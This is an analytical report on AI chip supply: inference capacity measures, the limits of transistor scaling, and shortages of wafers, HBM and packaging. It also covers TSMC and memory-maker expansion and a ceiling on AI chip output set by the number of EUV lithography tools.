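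The ratio also depends on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. Nexithon Technologies describes benchmark results from MLCommons, an industry body, for a rack of Rubin chips. The system produced 48,929 tokens a second when handling 1,536 requests at once, or 32 per user, while the same type of system handling five requests produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. Total output differed 61-fold on the same chip. A chipmaker can therefore make an older system look very poor by choosing a speed per user that the older system can barely reach. NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 at 160 tokens a second per user, which is close to the fast end of this range.

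Better serving systems can also raise capacity without new chips. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on one server with eight B300s for eight hours, using recorded sessions of AI coding agents. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared storage for the agents' earlier context raised output 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of input processing repeated earlier work. A fleet's inference capacity may therefore differ several-fold from an estimate based on hardware alone.

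### Worked example: one fleet, six sizes

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the number of GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 at 1.5 million. The size of this fleet in H100-equivalents depends on the measure:

| Measure | One GB300 in H100s | Fleet in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 3.6 million |
| Dense 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.53 | 3.8 million |
| Memory size | 3.6 | 5.4 million |
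| Dense 4-bit FLOP/s, against the H100's 8-bit | 7.6 | 11 million |
| Inference Performance Index, in eight-chip servers | 13 | 20 million |
| Inference Performance Index, in 72-chip racks | 25 | 38 million |

The fleet is equivalent to 3.8 million H100s for an 8-bit training run and about ten times as many, or 38 million, for running agents. The 38 million isn't comparable to the total of 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by then, because the 20 million is based on 8-bit FLOP/s. Finding these chips' share of the world's agentic capacity would require applying the index to every other chip as well.

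It would also be a mistake to multiply 38 million by the number of tokens an H100 produces when answering short questions, because the factor of 25 applies to long agentic tasks. On short requests to a small model that fits easily on one H100, the GB300's advantage would be much closer to its lead in bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

### How much further transistors can shrink

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when smaller transistors will stop making chips faster. Its model, fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, explains almost all of their progress by transistor size and the number of cores, the units that work in parallel. Smaller transistors leave room for more cores. The model assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nm, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that the practical limit is probably between that and 3 nm.

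On the median projection, transistors reach their minimum size around 2030. Designers can keep adding cores until around 2033 by building each one from fewer transistors, after which performance stays flat. The model projects that this plateau will begin between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Rubin already reaches 1.3e14, so the top of the range is less than eight times as fast as Rubin.

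AI chips might improve more than eightfold, because the model excludes Tensor Cores, which do nearly all of the arithmetic in AI. Rubin's 8-bit speed is about 135 times its ordinary 32-bit speed, compared with 30 times for the H100, so AI performance has grown much faster than the 32-bit speed in the model. The model also leaves out die stacking. A 2021 estimate by the writer Veedrac, which Epoch AI cites, put the remaining improvement in transistor density at 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. But stacked dies are harder to cool, and each layer needs its own silicon.

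The date is also uncertain because the model uses process node names as a proxy for transistor size. A name such as "3 nm" no longer matches any physical dimension of the transistor, so the numbers in the names could keep falling after transistors stop shrinking, or the reverse. A 2022 industry roadmap, which Epoch AI also cites, projected that chip features would shrink more slowly and level off in size around 2028.

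The limit makes little difference to forecasts to 2030, because chips that enter service by then will mostly use processes that already exist or are close to production. It matters more in the 2030s. If energy efficiency stopped improving in 2033, operators in 2040 would need about six times as much electricity for the same computation as they would if efficiency had kept doubling every 2.7 years. Better design and stacking would probably close part of that gap. Chip production would also have to grow faster. To sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing power, manufacturers would have to make about 1.6 times as many chips as the year before if each chip improves 1.6-fold a year, but 2.1 times as many if the improvement slows to 1.2-fold.

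## Working out how many chips the available inputs can make

Since 2023, the inputs in short supply for AI chips have been processor wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. Comparing how much of each input one chip uses with the world's supply gives an estimate of how many chips factories can make.

### How an accelerator is made

TSMC makes processors on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across. Lithography machines print the same circuit many times on each wafer, which TSMC then cuts into separate dies. Defects spoil some dies, and the share that works is called the yield. Yield is lower for large dies such as the H100's because each has more area where a defect can land.

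Memory makers build HBM by stacking layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs, on a base die that controls them. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the layers. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes an H100 as one processor die with six positions for memory around it. Five hold 16 GB stacks, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for structural support. TechInsights' teardown of a B200, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), found eight stacks around its two processor dies. The B300 has more memory than the B200 because its stacks have twelve layers instead of eight, according to SemiAnalysis.

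TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The two sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, which is mounted on a base that connects to the circuit board. Each HBM stack has 1,024 data connections, 16 times as many as an ordinary memory module, and a circuit board can't fit that many in so little space. TSMC makes interposers on wafers too, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month. The H100 uses a silicon interposer (CoWoS-S). Silicon interposers large enough for two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks are prone to cracking, so Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a different material.

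If packaging fails, the processor dies and memory in the package are lost as well.

### The formulas

Epoch AI calculates the inputs for a given number of chips as follows:

logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = units × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Logic wafers carry processors. For a chip with two processor dies, "dies per wafer" means the number of die pairs per wafer. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes all three inputs.

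The table applies the formulas to one million H100s and one million B300s.

| | One million H100s | One million B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Dies (or pairs of dies) per wafer | 65 | 32.5 |
| Die yield | 60% | 60% |
| Packages per packaging wafer | 30 | 17 |
| Packaging yield | 97% | 90% |
| HBM per chip | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| **Logic wafers needed** | 26,400 | 57,000 |
| **Packaging wafers needed** | 34,400 | 65,400 |
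| **HBM needed, at $15 per GB** | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Share of 2025 logic wafers (3–5 nm) | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Share of 2025 packaging wafers | 5% | 10% |
| Share of 2025 HBM | 4% | 14% |

The 60% die yield and the $15 memory price are Epoch AI's central estimates for the B200. They are reasonable for the other chips too, because all the dies are about the same size and are made with related processes, though the H100's older memory may have cost a little less. Epoch AI puts CoWoS-S yields at 95–99% and CoWoS-L yields somewhat lower, and the 90% packaging yield is an assumption consistent with that. The numbers of dies and packages per wafer come from fitting rectangles onto a 300 mm disc. For the B300, this gives 17 packages per wafer, or about 15 good ones at 90% yield, which matches the cost data. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting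 for half* estimates $1,100 of packaging per chip, and a CoWoS-L wafer costs about $17,000, which also implies about 15 good packages per wafer.

Neither chip uses much of the world's logic capacity. All of 2025's inputs could have made about 19 million H100s before packaging ran out, or 7.3 million B300s before HBM ran out. The limiting input differs because a B300 needs twice as much packaging as an H100 but 3.6 times as much HBM. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, the B300s would have matched the 8-bit computing power of 18 million H100s, so the newer design would not have increased total computing power, but it would have provided about 40% more memory.

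Chip companies sold about 14 million H100-equivalents that year. Sales somewhat below the ceiling are to be expected, since other buyers took some of the inputs and some finished chips went unsold.

Both yields are uncertain, but the packaging yield has more effect on how many chips can be made. If the die yield were 40%, the lowest value Epoch AI considers for the B200, a million B300s would need 50% more logic wafers, but that would still be only 2.2% of the 2025 supply. If the packaging yield were 70% instead of 90%, the same number of chips would need 29% more of every input, and the HBM limit would fall from 7.3 million chips to 5.7 million.

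### How much of each input AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset that applies these formulas to the chips of the four largest US designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

The supply of these inputs has to be estimated indirectly. TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts, but it reports revenue for each process node, or generation of chip-making technology. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis's estimate for TSMC was about 4% lower, at 385,000. If TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced capacity, the worldwide total is about 445,000. For HBM, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year.

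On the demand side, Epoch AI starts from chip sales and shifts them earlier, because TSMC finishes a processor wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. It then adds chips that designers made but didn't sell. When the US government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of them, or 600,000 to 700,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia also reportedly held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. An estimate based only on sales would miss the wafers, memory and packaging used in these unsold chips.

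| Input | Four designers, 2024 | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 66% | 90% | 46% | 69% |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | 82% without Amazon | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | 7% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

Epoch AI has published different figures for 2025. The table follows its methodology, but one of its charts shows the four designers using over 90% of both HBM and packaging and about 12% of advanced logic. Most of the difference probably comes from timing. The chart compares chips sold in 2025 with the inputs available when factories were making them, and Epoch AI assumes that logic wafers came 16 weeks before the sale. Supply was still growing, so the earlier period had only 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, compared with 3.8 million in calendar 2025. Dividing the same consumption by the smaller supply raises the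 logic share from 10% to between 11% and 12%. A range of 10–12% for logic is therefore safer than either figure alone.

Figures for single quarters are less reliable than annual ones because they depend on the assumed delays and on when Nvidia built up its inventory. Epoch AI warns against treating the remainder as spare capacity, because some of it went to designers outside the dataset and some is error.

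HBM's share is measured in dollars, so demand and supply have to be calculated with prices from the same period. At $15 per GB, the $35 billion market of 2025 was about 2.3 billion GB. If prices double, the market's dollar value doubles with no increase in the amount of memory.

### Packaging, the limit until early 2025

When demand for H100s took off in 2023, processors were easy to get. Patel and colleagues reported that July that sales of phones and PCs had slumped and that TSMC's 5 nm lines were running below 70% of capacity. Nvidia had TSMC make H100 wafers early and store them, nearly complete, until there was enough packaging capacity to use them. Packaging and HBM had no such spare capacity, because AI chips already used most of the supply of both.

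TSMC expanded packaging quickly:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–140,000 |

Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, but other forecasts are higher. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a forecast of 120,000 to 130,000 from the market research firm TrendForce. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that TSMC is aiming for 140,000.

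These are monthly rates at the end of each year, so multiplying them by twelve overstates the year's output. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 140,000 wafers a month during 2026, TSMC can package about 1.26 million wafers that year, not the 1.68 million that twelve months at 140,000 would give. Creative Strategies reports that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 wafers for 2026, roughly half of the year's output, which fits the lower figure. At 15 good packages per wafer, that is enough for about 10 million chips the size of a B300.

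Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to about 85% for the rest of the year as TSMC added capacity faster than they could fill it.

### Memory, the limit in late 2025

The four designers' use of HBM, by contrast, rose from about two-thirds of the supply in 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the last. Nvidia was moving to the B300 and Google to the TPUv7, both of which carry more memory than earlier chips. Meanwhile, US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled memory in advance. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. The controls left more HBM for US designers, but their demand grew fast enough to absorb it.

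Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM production to HBM, but they get much less memory from each wafer. S&P Global (2026) reports that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit, according to Micron, and that the ratio is rising. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) puts the ratio at about three for recent HBM and nearly four for HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin chips.

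HBM takes more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM partly because the vertical wires and the circuits for so many connections take up room on each die that ordinary DRAM would use to store data. Stacking also lowers the yield, as Naji, an analyst at the investment firm William Blair, notes. One bad layer or joint can ruin a whole stack, so if each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 98% chance of being sound, only 78% of the stacks work. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers struggle to reach, so they have to reject some stacks that work but are too slow. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an HBM die stores half as much per square millimetre as ordinary DRAM and 70% of the dies end up in a usable stack. Each gigabyte would then take 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7) = 2.9 times as much wafer area, before counting any losses in ordinary DRAM.

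Estimates of how much memory AI chips could take from consumers can be wrong if they ignore this ratio. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 3.5 billion GB of ordinary DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. But converting the same wafers to HBM, at three or four GB of DRAM for each GB of HBM, would add only 20–27% to the HBM supply, and only if memory makers had enough equipment to stack it.

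They also have less reason to convert than before. The shortage has pushed up the price of ordinary DRAM so much that its profit margins now match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI chip designers will have to pay more for additional HBM in the next round of contracts.

### 3 nm wafers and memory, the limits in 2026

The AI industry used a tenth of the world's advanced logic wafers. It had plenty of room to grow in 2024 and 2025, when chip designers who wanted more wafers could outbid phone and PC makers for them. It may have less room in 2026, because that tenth is a share of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers combined, and the main families of AI chips, most of which were made at 5 nm, are converging on 3 nm. Nvidia is moving with Rubin and Amazon with Trainium3, while Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 were already there.

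Phone and PC chips used TSMC's 3 nm process before AI chips did. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel all use it, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, TSMC used about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 but has used close to 100% or more since late 2025. It gets above 100% partly by delaying maintenance. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, which is at least 20% more than Epoch AI's estimate of output in late 2025 but still less than demand.

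Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, many of which are also moving to 3 nm. They calculate that moving a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers, about 109,000, to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. Epoch AI's formula, with two large dies per chip and a 60% yield, gives about 18 per wafer. Chiam and colleagues' figure is probably lower because it accounts for the other chips that each Rubin needs, and perhaps for a worse yield. An estimate that counts only the accelerator's own dies could therefore overstate output nearly threefold when 3 nm wafers are the limit.

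A rough calculation shows how many Rubins each input could support if AI companies bought nothing else in 2026:

| Input available to AI in 2026 | Amount | Rubins it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 1.2 million | 7–8 million |
| HBM | 4.3 billion GB | 13–14 million |
| Packaging wafers | 1.0–1.26 million | 16–19 million |

The wafer figure is 60% of a year's output at the second-quarter rate. The HBM figure follows from Chiam and colleagues' estimate of demand. The packaging row is calculated on the assumption that a Rubin takes up as much of a wafer as a B300 and has the same packaging yield.

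On these numbers, 3 nm wafers run out well before the other inputs. But AI companies also buy Blackwell chips, which use 5 nm-class wafers, and Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. Blackwell chips also need HBM, so they take up memory that the 3 nm shortage would otherwise leave unused, and both inputs can limit production in the same year. This may be why analysts disagree about which is tighter. Chiam and colleagues name 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, while TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* says the limit moved from packaging to HBM in the first half of 2026.

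Packaging supply has eased but is still tight. TechSoda cites a projection that TSMC's shortfall will narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. TSMC has little reason to close the gap completely, because extra packaging capacity would sit idle without processors to package. Individual companies can also face a different limit from the industry as a whole. CNAS notes that analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million because packaging was limited.

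Later reports show no sign of relief. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and packaging were all still in short supply in September. By August, memory makers had settled much of the allocation of their 2027 output, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han 2026). SK Hynix has reportedly committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts and thinks the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). New factories take years to build, so for now a designer who wants more of these inputs mostly has to take them from other buyers.

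### Why older chips compete with newer ones

CNAS argues that every H200 uses capacity that could go to a more advanced chip. When uncertainty over export rules stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin.

The overlap is clearest for memory. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025 contain about 99 million GB of HBM3E, enough for 343,000 B300s. Those B300s would provide 870,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter more than the H200s. Rubin uses HBM4, which takes about a third more wafer area per gigabyte than HBM3E, so the same memory wafers would supply enough for roughly 257,000 Rubins. Each Rubin is worth 8.8 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so together they would provide 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as the H200s.

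Competition for processors is less direct. The H200's die is made on a 5 nm-class line and Rubin's on a 3 nm line, so cancelling an H200 wafer doesn't automatically yield another Rubin wafer. Cancelling one can still help, because TSMC is moving some steps of 3 nm production to other factories to get more out of its 3 nm lines. Packaging needs overlap only partly. H200s use CoWoS-S, which had some spare capacity in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was still in short supply, and Nvidia has also had Amkor, an outside packaging company, assemble H200s for China. Exporting H200s therefore mainly reduces the memory available to other buyers, and would affect them much less if HBM stopped being scarce.

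## Estimating how fast chip factories can grow

Chip designers can take wafers and memory from one another in the short run, but total output grows only when chipmakers add factories (fabs). According to CNAS, a fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. A data centre takes less than a year, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. AI developers can therefore increase their demand for chips much faster than chipmakers can increase supply.

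### Why output responds slowly

Clean rooms account for much of the delay. Their filters replace all the air about every three seconds, because a single speck of dust can destroy a chip. A new process node takes even longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high output.

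Output in 2026 and 2027 therefore depends on decisions chipmakers made when they were cautious. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush for AI chips. The chipmakers had just been through a glut. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders, then couldn't get enough chips when demand recovered. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers responded by placing duplicate orders, and chipmakers built more capacity than buyers actually needed.

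Memory makers have suffered more often from gluts, which have reduced the industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. These three were losing money on memory in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Patel says memory prices took about a year to reflect AI demand, and the companies took another three to six months to start construction, so few new memory fabs will be ready before late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers could once raise output a lot by fitting more data on each wafer, but CNAS notes that these gains have stalled over the past decade, so more memory now requires more fabs.

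TSMC has been careful too. Asked whether AI demand was real, Wei replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. According to Patel, it would also rather make Amazon's ordinary processors than its Trainium chips, because it expects the processor business to grow more steadily. When Google asked for more TPUs after demand for its models jumped in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

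Caution also compounds along the supply chain, since each supplier tends to plan for a little less than its customers want. For example, if Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss (which makes the mirrors in ASML's machines) each planned for 90% of what their customers asked for, Zeiss would build enough for only about 66% of what AI developers wanted.

### What chipmakers are building now

TSMC's capital spending has risen sharply. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put it at about $100 billion over the previous three years, with about $40 billion in the last of them. In July 2026, TSMC raised its budget for the year to $60–64 billion. *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the company kept that budget in October while raising its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, and UBS expects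 $90 billion (Zhang, 2026, *台积电法说会*, "TSMC earnings call"). Because factories take time to build, most of this money will produce chips in 2028 or later.

The transcript gives these dates for TSMC's next fabs and processes:

| Project | Process | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
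| Another new fab in Tainan | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Several sites in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Already under way; annual capacity to more than double in 2027 |
| First A14 production | A14, the node after 2 nm | 2028 |

TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but it now plans four more 3 nm fabs. It announced the second Tainan fab in October and brought the Arizona date forward slightly. It is also converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm work. A fab's output is small when volume production starts, so these projects will add little to supply in 2027.

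The extra 2 nm capacity will help AI indirectly at first. Patel says only phone chips could use the 2 nm process in early 2026, with AI chips to follow. As Apple moves its phone chips to 2 nm, it frees up 3 nm wafers for AI chips.

In the transcript, Wei says TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction. Zhang's summary puts the count at nearly 25, but the lower number fits Wei's breakdown of 13 fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. Some will do packaging, so the total overstates the number of new wafer fabs. In July, TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total commitment there to $265 billion. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, with timing that depends on the market.

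TSMC has become more concerned about equipment supply. In July its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. In October he said supply was tight, though TSMC was still planning well ahead with its suppliers.

Memory makers are looking for space they can use sooner. Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older kinds of chips, and Patel reports that SK Hynix and Samsung are trying hard to fit more production into existing sites. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in December 2025 that supply would remain well short of demand for the foreseeable future.

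### The EUV ceiling

Patel expects clean rooms to be the main limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. ASML's production limits the number of EUV machines, and dividing that number by the machines needed per gigawatt gives a ceiling on AI chip output.

The calculation starts with the number of wafers needed to make one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. An EUV tool prints one circuit layer across a whole wafer before moving to the next wafer, so Patel counts passes, where a pass is one wafer going through a tool once. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers, about 20 of which need EUV.

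| Wafers in one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm | 6,000 | 0.9 million with memory |
| Memory | 170,000 | – |
| Total | 231,000 | about 2 million |

Patel doesn't say how many passes each memory wafer needs. If a 5 nm wafer needs no more passes than a 3 nm one, the total implies about five per memory wafer.

A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

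75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = 591,000 passes

Two million passes therefore take 3.4 tools a full year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. Patel expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, which brings the total to about 700. If they all worked on AI chips, they could make

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of chips a year

The 3.5 tools cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of what the data centre that their output fills costs. EUV is an odd bottleneck because AI companies could easily pay more for the machines, but Patel argues that money couldn't expand production quickly. The light source comes from San Diego, one moving stage from Connecticut, and the other stage and the optics from Europe. Each machine has about 18 precisely coated mirrors. Probably fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the optics, and their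 skills take years to learn. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

The ceiling is far above current production. Patel expects the United States to add roughly 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, making the chips for that capacity would occupy about 70 tools, a quarter of those that exist. If every tool were used for AI chips, their output could grow tenfold by 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. After that, output could grow only as fast as the number of tools, and 100 new tools would add 14% to a stock of 700. Better chips and faster tools would raise both rates.

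### Testing the assumptions

ASML's output affects the answer less than one might expect, because existing tools and the next two years' production already make up more than half of the 700. Elsewhere in the interview, Patel says ASML is growing from 60 tools a year, not 70, but lowering each year's count by ten would reduce the total by only about 50. If ASML beat Patel's forecast and made 110 tools in 2028, 150 in 2029 and 200 in 2030, the total would be about 885 and the ceiling would rise to about 250 GW. But many of those tools would arrive too late to make chips for 2030.

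The same problem affects Patel's own total. A machine that ASML ships in late 2030 makes no chips that year. Counting only the 600 or so machines that chipmakers should have by the end of 2029 lowers the ceiling to about 170 GW.

Faster tools would raise this estimate. Patel leaves out speed improvements for simplicity, but ASML's tools have more than doubled in capability since the first ones. ASML is also working to raise the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000. If the tools it delivers from 2026 on were 30% faster than the current average, 700 tools would do the work of about 825, enough for about 240 GW.

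The share of tools that work on AI chips matters more than any of this. EUV tools also print phone and PC processors and the memory in almost every kind of device. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, but phone chips will fill much of the 2 nm capacity that year. For memory, CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, while in March Patel still attributed more than half to consumer devices. If AI gets half to three-quarters of all EUV capacity, Patel's 200 GW falls to 100–150 GW.

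Patel's count of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt looks high at first. If Rubins had the same overheads as H100s, each would take 4,200–5,400 W of data-centre capacity, so a gigawatt would run about 185,000–235,000 of them. That would be only about four Rubins per wafer, compared with 6.4 in Chiam and colleagues' estimate, which also comes from SemiAnalysis.

The two SemiAnalysis figures agree if a gigawatt runs about 350,000 Rubins at 2,800 W each. That power per chip is plausible for a rack of 72 chips that share their other equipment, particularly if Patel's gigawatt excludes cooling. If so, 200 GW is about 70 million Rubins a year, and the data centres would need more than 200 GW once cooling is included. In dense 8-bit arithmetic, 70 million Rubins equal about 620 million H100-equivalents, 44 times what chip companies sold in 2025.

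A ceiling in gigawatts can also mislead when chips become more efficient. TSMC says that A14 will use 25–30% less power than 2 nm at the same speed. If every square millimetre of silicon drew 25% less power, each gigawatt of chips would contain a third more silicon and need a third more EUV passes. The ceiling would fall from 200 GW to 150 GW, even though the fabs would be making just as many chips.

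The calculation also leaves out the buildings that hold the tools. Chips for 200 GW would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, or about 920,000 a month, more than five times TSMC's 3 nm capacity in mid-2026. Patel notes that no company makes a million wafers a month on any one process. Chips for 100 GW would take about 460,000 wafers a month, 2.7 times the mid-2026 capacity. TSMC might approach that by 2030 with its new 3 nm fabs and the 2 nm capacity that AI chips will later use. Even 100 GW a year therefore depends on TSMC expanding unusually fast, and 200 GW would need much more construction than TSMC has announced.

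Even the full 200 GW would not meet everyone's demand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, or 52 GW a year, which is 26% of Patel's ceiling. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will need similar amounts, and Elon Musk has talked about putting 100 GW a year into space.

### Ways round the limit

Chipmakers could make AI chips on older processes that need little or no EUV. The interviewer suggested reviving 7 nm production, since Nvidia's 7 nm A100 is still about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Patel replied that the real gap is larger because big models run across many chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors keep more of the work on one chip, so less data has to cross the slower links. As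 evidence, Patel said that Blackwell runs two Chinese models about 20 times as fast as Hopper when each user gets 100 tokens a second.

This example is inconclusive because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on the same class of process, so most of the 20-fold gain must have come from design and networking. Engineers could bring some of that gain to a new 7 nm chip. Patel accepts this and thinks companies might go back to 7 nm if they become desperate enough for computing power.

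Memory is a more serious obstacle. Suppose TSMC could make A100s on 150,000 7 nm wafers a month (the interviewer's rough figure). If die count and yield matched the H100's, each wafer would give about 38 chips, and a year's output would be 68 million A100s, or 22 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the industry sold in 2025. But at 80 GB each, the A100s would need 5.4 billion GB of HBM, more than the whole AI industry's expected demand for 2026. They would also need about twice that year's supply of advanced packaging. Older processes would help only if memory and packaging became plentiful while 3 nm wafers stayed scarce.

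Using ordinary DRAM instead of HBM could increase the memory supply, because each wafer yields three or four times as many gigabytes. But one stack of the HBM4 in Rubin supplies about 2.5 TB per second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge supplies only 64–128 GB per second, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel also doubts that many customers would accept much slower answers in return for lower prices, even from agents that work for hours.

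Phones and PCs are the largest remaining source of existing capacity. Patel expects phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027 as memory prices rise. CNAS cites analysts who expect a fall of only 13% in 2026. Memory use would fall by a smaller percentage than sales, because cheap phones, which contain the least memory, disappear first. There is even less capacity left to take at 3 nm. If AI already has 86% of the output in 2027, taking the rest would give it a one-time increase of only 16% in wafers.

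New companies could enter the market. Musk plans a fab called Terafab that would process a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but doubts that a newcomer could quickly develop a manufacturing process, which depends on decades of accumulated knowledge. According to Wei, a new process takes TSMC five to seven years even with that knowledge, which supports Patel's doubts.

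Terafab would also need the same EUV tools as other fabs. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, a million wafers a month would take about 400 tools, roughly four years of ASML's output at 100 a year. A new fab can relieve a shortage of clean rooms, but when EUV tools are the limit, it mostly takes them from other fabs. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. The two sides had not reached an agreement.

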